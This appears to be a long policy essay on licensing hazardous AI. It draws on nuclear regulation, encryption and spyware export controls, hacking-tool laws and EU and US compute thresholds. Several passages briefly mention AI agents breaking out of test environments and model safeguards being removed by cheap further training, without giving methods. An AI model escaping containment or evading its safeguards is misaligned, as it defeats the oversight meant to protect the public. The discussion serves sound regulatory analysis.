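Regulators licensed nuclear reactors for two decades before anyone could calculate the risk. They assumed that things would go wrong and asked whether the public would still be safe. AI regulators, who also lack risk estimates, could do the same by requiring developers to assume that the model will try to break out and that the filters will fail, and then to show that the remaining protections are enough. A reviewer could check this argument, although it would not produce a probability of harm.

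### Safety cases

The usual way to present such an argument is a safety case, in which a developer sets out structured reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must write safety cases, and the UK began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. AI companies have started to adopt the method. In 2025, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

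A safety case for a hacking test might begin with the claim that the agent can't harm outsiders. The developer would support this with smaller claims, for instance that the test machines have no internet connection, that filters would block an attack if they did, and that a staff member would notice and stop the run if the filters failed. Each claim needs its own evidence. To check the first, someone could try to reach an outside website from a test machine just before the run.

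That simple check would probably have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins. A safety case is useful because someone has to write down what everybody has assumed and then look for proof.

A safety case can also become an exercise in paperwork. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that its safety case, only a few years old, was full of errors, and blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long. An AI company with a launch date has an even stronger reason to assume its system is safe. So it matters whether the company must convince an outside regulator, as a reactor operator must convince the NRC, or reviews its safety case itself.

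Several works in Hatz's review deal with this problem. Judge and colleagues want a single outside body to oversee AI developers, as do Manheim and colleagues. Stein and colleagues would let private firms audit a company's management and security but keep the most safety-critical tests of models in public hands. Ortega recommends that companies decide in advance which incidents they must report. These modest proposals don't depend on AI being like a reactor in other ways.

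### Counting plutonium

Nuclear safeguards address a different risk, that a country will use a civilian nuclear programme to make weapons. Most countries accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

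The inspections rely on bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure only 500 kg, they need to find out what happened to the other 10 kg. They also use cameras, seals on containers, and swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

The IAEA judges a gap in a plant's nuclear material accounts against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so some critics think the figures are too high. Measurement error is also a problem in large plants. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

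Nuclear safeguards give inspectors a physical quantity to look for and a threshold for concern. AI policy has nothing that does this as well. The closest equivalent is a compute threshold, but a FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, not how many copies exist or who has them.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. According to Hatz, supporters want an agency to set standards, do technical research, promote safe uses and carry out inspections. Many of the works she reviewed discuss the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its limits.

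The IAEA itself has some of these limits. In 1992, its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The accounting had detected the discrepancy, but the agency could not make the country comply.

Other objections concern AI. Chesterman, Cha, and Law and Ho all say that software is hard to monitor when it is spread widely and changes fast. Hausenloy and Dennis add that AI may develop faster than an international institution can respond. The nuclear timetable supports this concern. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. The jump in AISI's hacking results, by comparison, took eight months.

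The more promising proposals give an agency something physical to inspect. Sastry and colleagues want to govern the advanced chips needed for training, since only a few companies make them and they can't be sent over the internet. Baker, who studied how countries verify nuclear arms treaties, thinks inspectors could make verifying AI agreements no harder than verifying those treaties has been, if they focus on chips and start preparing early. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have a group of countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny chips to countries that stay out.

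Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also say that releasing a model's weights creates a danger with no direct nuclear parallel. An agency could account for every chip in the world and still miss a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra, which would need far fewer chips to run than the model needed for training.

A few writers would go beyond inspection. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this to a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve the American lead, and they warn that rivals will reject any AI proposal that seems to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless want to revive international control. They admit that it has no modern precedent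 and would require countries to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

### Who pays for an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could have bankrupted them. The act makes the plant's operator financially responsible, even if a supplier is at fault. The owner of each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors must also contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for the rest.

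Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island in 1979, so no accident has reached the higher layers of coverage. Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, since the public would bear the cost of a severe accident. But removing it would not necessarily help victims. Japan set no limit on the operator's liability, and the company that ran Fukushima still needed enormous amounts of government money to compensate them.

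According to Hatz, Trout proposes nuclear liability as a precedent for AI disasters. If an AI firm caused $500 billion of harm, for example, a $16 billion pool would cover about 3% of it. The biggest AI companies are much richer than most electricity companies, so they could fund a larger pool, but no plausible pool could cover the whole loss.

The shared payments may be more useful as an incentive than as compensation. Reactor owners who must help pay for each other's accidents have good reason to watch each other, and American operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. A similar arrangement among AI companies would make each company care about the others' testing. It would also give a cautious company some protection against a careless rival, which ordinary competition does not.

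Nuclear liability rules depend on knowing who the operator is. A reactor has one operator and a fixed location. When an AI agent causes harm, the developer and the customer who gave it a task may both have been partly in control. With an open-weight model, the operator may be an anonymous person with a rented computer and no insurance. A law could make the developer pay in every case, but then few developers would publish the weights of capable models. Some people would welcome that, but the law would then be restricting open weights as well as compensating victims.

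### Uranium and files

The most obvious difference between nuclear material and AI is physical. Highly enriched uranium is scarce, expensive to make and radioactive, and enrichment plants are hard to hide. An AI model is stored as files, which can exist in any number of places at once. Copying them may take only hours and leaves the originals in place, so a count would not reveal a theft. Secrecy is a weak substitute for scarcity. In his study of the wartime bomb project, Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite the security at Los Alamos, and he expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak as well.

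Nuclear experts know more about their technology than AI developers do, and this matters just as much for licensing. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction, and the answer does not change from year to year. Engineers have decades of data on how often valves stick. AI developers have little failure data, and much of it describes models they have since replaced.

The treaty bargain has no clear AI counterpart either. Countries gave up the right to build nuclear bombs, which most did not want anyway, and kept nuclear power. Nobody can separate AI so neatly, since the same model can find security flaws for a hospital or for the gang attacking it. A government that agreed not to develop frontier models would give up the useful technology along with the dangerous one. It might accept guaranteed access to other countries' models in exchange, but those countries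 could later withdraw it.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would look like. Others note that everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

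Hatz thinks critics of the comparison make too much of these differences. She argues that learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and that the history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She is right about the first point. But talk of bombs and arms races can also make a rival seem like an enemy, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who also studied the Baruch Plan, blame secrecy and Cold War tension for part of its failure.

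On the whole, reactor licensing transfers to AI better than safeguards do. A regulator can ask a company to prove that its tests are secure even though nobody can count copies of a model. To do this, the regulator needs to know who the company is and have the power to refuse permission.

### The charge that licensing held nuclear power back

Opponents of AI licensing can point to what happened to nuclear power. President Trump said that China has opened 11 nuclear power plants in the past four years and the United States only one, as Neenan reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). Planning and building an American plant takes about a decade, and permits account for about 40% of that time, according to a *Scientific American* estimate quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026).

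Members of both parties have accepted at least part of this charge. In November 2026, the House of Representatives passed six bills on nuclear energy. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that a bill to ease the licensing of uranium enrichment plants passed by 394 votes to 3, and one on recycling fuel by 397 to 2. Four of the six also went into a much larger bill on permits for energy and infrastructure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later.

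The act's nuclear provisions are narrower than the political debate suggests. The NRC used to hold a hearing on every new reactor or enrichment licence, even if nobody objected. It can now skip the hearing if no affected person asks for one. Companies can start building an enrichment plant before they have a licence, but they lose their money if the NRC refuses it. According to the pro-nuclear newsletter genathekernel (2026), the Senate's earlier enrichment bill did not change the NRC's power to refuse a licence. The act also lets the NRC pay some staff more. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes that the act's deadlines for issuing permits do not apply to nuclear authorisations.

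Congress left out a bill to change the role of the NRC's independent committee of safety advisers. Democrats had warned in July that one of the nuclear proposals could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*). The NRC is also loosening its own rules. Its proposal follows an executive order telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). In *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, Finan (2026) welcomes efficiency but thinks the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

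Licensing does not explain most of the cost. The two most recently completed American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licence in 2012, four years after their owners applied. Construction then took more than eleven years, and the total cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. Regulators can also add to construction costs, as they did after Three Mile Island by changing the requirements for half-built plants. But Erik Cothron of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors, calls financing the industry's biggest hurdle.

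Slow licensing would do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor can still run for sixty years after a four-year wait for approval, but an AI model would be obsolete by then. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, so it would need specialists from the start and the power to raise salaries, as the NRC has just gained.

The new rule for enrichment plants might also suit AI, with one change. A company can safely build an enrichment plant before it has a licence because the empty building contains no uranium. An AI company could likewise build a data centre at its own risk while a regulator examined its plans. But a capable model may become hazardous as soon as it starts to use tools during training, so the company would need its licence before the training run, when the regulator would have the least evidence about the model.

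## Earlier attempts to control software: encryption, hacking tools and model weights

Software is much easier to copy than uranium, but since the 1990s governments have restricted encryption, spyware, hacking tools and, briefly, the weights of the largest AI models. None of these attempts went smoothly, and the reasons are relevant to any rule for hazardous AI.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, so the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but exporters still had to apply for a licence.

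The rules defined "export" to include posting a program on a website that foreigners could visit and showing one to a foreigner inside the United States. Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Ohio, worried that he might not be able to accept foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that US export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any text into a short code and have many everyday uses, such as checking files for errors. He thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build encryption out of a hash function. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, a program that took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, an English explanation of it and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

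Snuffle showed that a rule naming a dangerous function can miss the harmless-looking part that supplies most of it. A list of hazardous AI models would have the same weakness. It could, for example, include the attack kits that Britain's NCSC has described but leave out the models that make them capable.

The controls also failed to keep some encryption software from spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Since the rules did not cover printed code, PGP's developers later published the program as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them into working software.

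For years, American companies could generally export only weak encryption, and they complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In 1995, a French researcher used idle computers to break a message protected by this weak encryption in eight days. The government announced a new policy in September 1999, which took effect the following January. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Anyone could publish free encryption source code after emailing the government the code's web address. Restrictions remained on exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

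The old policy, meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, was still making Americans less safe fifteen years after it ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade encryption, because developers had never removed it.

### Is code speech?

While the government was changing its policy, Bernstein and Junger were challenging it in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American judges are particularly hostile to "prior restraint", which means making people get official permission before they speak.

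In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel sided with Bernstein, two judges to one. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The National Security Agency wanted officials to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. They concluded that source code did not lose its protection as speech because it also had a useful function.

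The judges objected to this licensing scheme because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, an application could remain with the president indefinitely, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. They did not rule out all licensing, and they stressed that much software is not expressive.

The third judge, Thomas Nelson, thought they had misunderstood what source code is for. He compared it to a tool for building an encryption machine and argued that most people who wanted the code had no interest in the author's ideas and just wanted to keep their messages secret.

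The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its 1999 decision in Bernstein's favor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. The government then relaxed the rules, the court dismissed the appeal, and in 2003 a judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The 1999 opinion is not binding, though it is often quoted as having established that code is speech.

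The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal weight. Officials had told Junger that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic version containing the encryption code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that the harms were real and that the rule would directly reduce them. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law could target what the program did even though the code was speech.

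Nobody knows how an American court would treat the weights of an AI model. The Ninth Circuit judges left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, and weights look more like object code than like Bernstein's source code. They are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Judge Nelson's argument about tools fits them well. But researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study and build on them, which is a normal part of scientific communication.

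A government that wanted to license the publication of model weights would be wise to assume that the weights have some legal protection. It would need clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts. It would also need evidence, which is stronger for some hazards than for others. AISI's tests would be fairly strong evidence for a rule about hacking ability, while the biology trial with novices would help opponents of a rule about biological hazards.

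### Spyware and the people who fight it

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about forty countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its controls have legal force in a member country only once that country writes them into its own rules. In December 2013, the members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the target was spyware known as "state trojans". Reports had linked Western surveillance technology to human rights abuses in Bahrain, Libya and elsewhere.

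Under the definition, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

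Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps. To convince the manufacturer, she writes a short program that gets past a pump's protections and makes the pump run a harmless instruction she supplies. Her program meets both parts of the definition, just as spyware does, because it has to break into the pump to demonstrate the flaw convincingly. The knowledge she used to write it could count as controlled technology.

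The American draft made this problem much worse. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. The draft covered private research on vulnerabilities and products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and find the weak points. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capability, the ability to exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They could also demand to see parts of an applicant's source code.

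The rule drew strong protest. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands of licences, possibly tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug reports and conversations between its own engineers in different countries. They wanted a standing exemption for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer. The rule also created a perverse incentive to publish flaws, since published research was generally exempt but a private report to a foreign manufacturer might need a licence.

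A Commerce Department official tried to reassure researchers that the rule would not control vulnerability research, only tools for developing zero-days for sale. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, replied that researchers use the same tools for both, and that an academic demonstration differs from a commercial exploit only in that the exploit is for sale. EFF also noted that Britain's version of the Wassenaar controls was narrower, so some of the problems came from the American drafting, though it had significant objections to the original Wassenaar text too.

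After receiving almost 300 comments, the government dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members narrowed the control to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States published its new rule in the Federal Register (2021), which took effect in March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022).

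| | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence | Everywhere except Canada | Mainly for embargoed countries, and for certain governments and customers in others |
| Reporting a flaw to its maker | Might need a licence | Outside the controls on technology |
| When the exporter knows that the buyer plans a break-in | Officials weigh the case | The exporter loses the general exemption |

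The last row shows the important change. The 2015 draft was based mainly on what a tool could do, while the general exemption in the 2021 rule also depends on what the exporter "knows or has reason to know" about how the tool will be used. A penetration tester with the client's permission keeps the exemption, but an exporter who knows that the buyer means to spy on journalists does not.

It took more than eight years to get from the original agreement to a workable American rule, and problems remained. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), written after the renegotiation, still found many difficulties in fitting offensive security tools into international export controls. Two weeks after publishing the 2021 rule, the Commerce Department took a simpler approach by adding NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, to a list of organisations to which Americans cannot export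 without a licence. Naming a company avoids having to define its software, but it works only against companies whose misconduct has already been discovered.

An AI rule that defined hazardous models by hacking ability would catch defenders in the same way. Security teams want models that find unknown flaws in widely used software so that they can repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. AISI and the companies that test frontier models would need exemptions from the start. It would also be sensible to exempt reports of flaws to software makers, which the 2015 draft failed to do.

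### Crimes that depend on intent

Criminal law can restrict hacking tools based on the maker's intent instead of the tool's function. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 international treaty, requires its members to criminalise making or supplying hacking tools when the maker or supplier intends them to be used for crime. It expressly protects authorised testing of computer systems.

Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which came into force in 2008 and carries up to two years in prison. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an "article" intending it to be used to break into or disrupt a computer. An article can be any program or electronic data. Supplying an article while believing it is likely to be used this way is also an offence, even if the supplier does not intend that use.

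Security professionals objected to the word "likely" because defenders routinely use network scanners and password crackers, and everyone who distributes these tools knows that criminals use them too. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, responded with guidance telling prosecutors to consider whether a tool was developed solely for crime, is sold through legitimate channels and has many lawful users. These factors are sensible, but Parliament drafted the law too broadly, and the guidance relies on prosecutors' restraint to fix that.

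Germany had a similar argument over a 2007 law on hacking tools, and some researchers took their tools offline. In 2009, the country's Constitutional Court held that the law covers only programs designed for crime, so it does not cover tools with both good and bad uses.

These laws work against people like Adam Mudd, a British teenager who built Titanium Stresser, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline. It carried out more than 1.7 million attacks. Such services often claim to help people test their own sites, and a court can check that claim against the advertising, the customers and the targets. Mudd pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying an article for use in computer crime, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to two years' detention, later reduced to 21 months on appeal.

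This approach suits Yampolskiy's narrow sense of hazardous intelligent software, because the makers of malicious software have a malicious purpose. Someone who sells an AI attack kit on an underground market is in much the same position as Mudd. Evidence of intent will usually exist, because it is hard to sell a criminal tool without describing its use to buyers.

The developer of a general-purpose model wants people to write code, summarise documents and pay for a subscription, so no prosecutor could show that it intended a break-in. The offence based on belief would cover too much. A company whose model has millions of users must expect some of them to commit crimes with it, but the maker of any web browser must expect the same, and a test that makes every popular product criminal is useless. Under the prosecutors' guidance, widespread lawful use would count strongly against a charge. The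 break-ins of July 2026 are even harder to prosecute, because nobody intended them.

A legal test based on what a supplier knows works better when the supplier can see what its customers do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can notice that an account is attacking a hospital, and a law could reasonably punish it for continuing to serve that account. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot see how others use them. The American encryption rule of 2000 accounted for this by providing that posting source code where anyone could download it did not count as knowing about a prohibited export.

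### The weights rule that never took effect

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights. It was part of a larger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned advanced chips. The control covered closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold that few if any models had then passed. Companies needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The rule had exemptions for trusted companies, including those based in 18 allied countries, but the government would normally refuse applications for most other places.

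The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free to download. This was a reasonable choice, and it avoided a fight over free speech, because a company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to publish anything. But each advance in open models would narrow the rule's coverage. Leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. If the same held for general ability, and open developers used as much compute as closed ones, the exemption would cover most closed models within a year.

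Most of the opposition was about chips. Nvidia, which sells them, said the rule would hurt American leadership, and European officials disliked seeing some EU countries treated as less trustworthy than others. Anthropic supported the framework while asking for changes. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration called the rule burdensome and said it would damage relations with dozens of countries.

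The episode provides no evidence about whether a control on weights can work, because nobody had to obey this one. The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued another general control on weights since. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban all exports of AI technology to China, but Congress did not pass it.

Export law has nevertheless reached frontier models another way, through the government directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A directive to one company is much faster than a general rule and does not need a definition that fits every model. It also gives officials the wide discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. A company with lawyers and a relationship with the government may be able to negotiate, but a university group probably could not.

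### Making software and copying it

Bernstein wrote the encryption program Snuffle as a student. Controlling the creation of encryption would have required supervising everyone who had a computer and knew some mathematics, so the government could act only when people tried to share what they had written. Acting at that point restrained speech and usually came too late to control the software.

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity and money, so only a small number of companies can do it, and governments know who most of them are. A state could therefore require permission before training. Governments had no comparable way to control the development of encryption software.

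This might also make American rules easier to defend in court. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. An official could misuse a building permit to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but permit laws apply to everyone who builds and pose little danger of censorship. Requiring a safety permit to run a very large data centre would be rather like requiring a building permit. A rule that applied only to AI training, and let officials refuse a licence because they disliked what a model might say, would look more like press licensing.

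This advantage ends once a model is trained. The finished model is as easy to copy as PGP was, and altering it can be very cheap, as the MIT influenza experiment showed. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also tends to fall as methods and chips improve, so a model that only a few companies can train today may be within reach of many more in a few years. A training licence can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give defenders time to repair vulnerable software, but it can't keep that ability scarce permanently.

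## Deciding which systems count as hazardous

A law that requires a licence before training must specify which training runs need one. There is no official list of dangerous software like the one for pathogens, so lawmakers have tried five tests, based on a system's purpose, its training compute, its measured abilities, the size of its developer and the harm it could do.

Three laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act is the broadest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers only the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments in 2026 largely aligned its definitions with California's.

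| Test | Where the law uses it | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU bans and "high-risk" uses | Simple, reliable tools in sensitive fields | General-purpose models and accidents |
| Training compute | EU (above 10^25 FLOP), California and New York (above 10^26) | Large models with no dangerous ability | Efficient, copied or altered models |
| Measured capability | EU, as the legal definition behind its compute figure | Models that do well only in tests | Models that do badly only in tests |
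| Developer size | California and New York (revenue above $500 million) | Rich companies with harmless models | Small companies with dangerous models |
| Possible harm | California and New York (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage) | Far-fetched scenarios | Small harms that add up |

### What the system is for

The AI Act sorts most systems by their use. It bans some uses outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Amendments in July 2026 also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Other uses count as "high-risk", and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and policing among them.

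An official applies the test by checking the purpose the provider states in the system's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for software with one job. A program that ranks job applicants is a hiring tool however much compute went into it. Tech Policy Press's *Why context not compute is the key to AI governance* is right that a small system in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large model that never leaves the laboratory. But that comparison does not cover large models that do leave, as OpenAI's agents did.

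General-purpose models have no single purpose to examine. Before the AI Act was final, EU governments proposed treating such a system as high-risk if anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that a provider could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. Such an exclusion would not change what the model can do. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that depend on compute and capability.

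### Counting operations

A developer can work out a model's training compute by multiplying four numbers:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilisation. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 35% utilisation. Together the chips perform 1.75 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. They pass the EU's figure of 10^25 in less than a week.

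The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. If it were 25%, the company would have done only about 7 × 10^25 operations after 66 days and would still be below California's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service, therefore also discusses a method based on the size of the model and its training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. If the two methods give very different answers, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something.

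Compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that a model's abilities tend to rise with compute and that outsiders can in principle check the figure. Nothing else a regulator could measure before training predicts those abilities as well.

The two works differ on which training computation to count. The 2024 paper recommended counting only the main training run, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Erben and colleagues would by default include all computation that directly changes the weights of the released model, because developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training. SB 53 also counts the developer's later training. Counting later training is the better choice, because otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by moving work from the main run to a later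 stage.

### A presumption or a fixed line

In California, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however dangerous it is. The rule in the EU's AI Act is more flexible. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

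A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks such abilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked. The EU can therefore exempt models that were wrongly included and add models that were wrongly left out, though each correction takes time and evidence.

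Modified models are harder to deal with. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This sensibly spares a business that adapts a model to answer customers' questions. But a rule based on compute will almost never cover the removal of a model's safeguards, which took very little further training in the MIT influenza experiment.

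### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency for language models comes close to tripling every year. If it does triple every year, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years. That is far below California's threshold and also below the EU's.

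The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and only 2 with more than 10^26. It forecast that, if trends continued, 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 would be above 10^26 (median 81). Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold is most useful for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even if the EU raised its threshold tenfold, to 10^26, the rule would probably cover at least four times that many by the end of 2028.

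France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text still gave 10^25 in July 2026.

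Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models has to rise as developers spend more on compute, while one meant to control every model that could, for example, take over a company's network has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so raising the figure would be consistent with the Act. The best argument for leaving older but still dangerous abilities unregulated is that defenders will have better models, but this argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons.

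Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability at any given time. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and generally weaker model. A threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for this change, including that some models learn from text written by other models, and some do better when they spend more computation on each answer. A count of training compute does not include the computation spent on answers.

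One possible remedy is to set different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, applied reporting requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was reasonable, because a small model that designs proteins might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. But the approach requires officials to know in advance which kinds of data are dangerous, and the evidence on AI and biology is still weak.

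### When a rule measures the wrong thing

Training compute is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what lawmakers care about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines what happens when a proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. Proxies are often worth having. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

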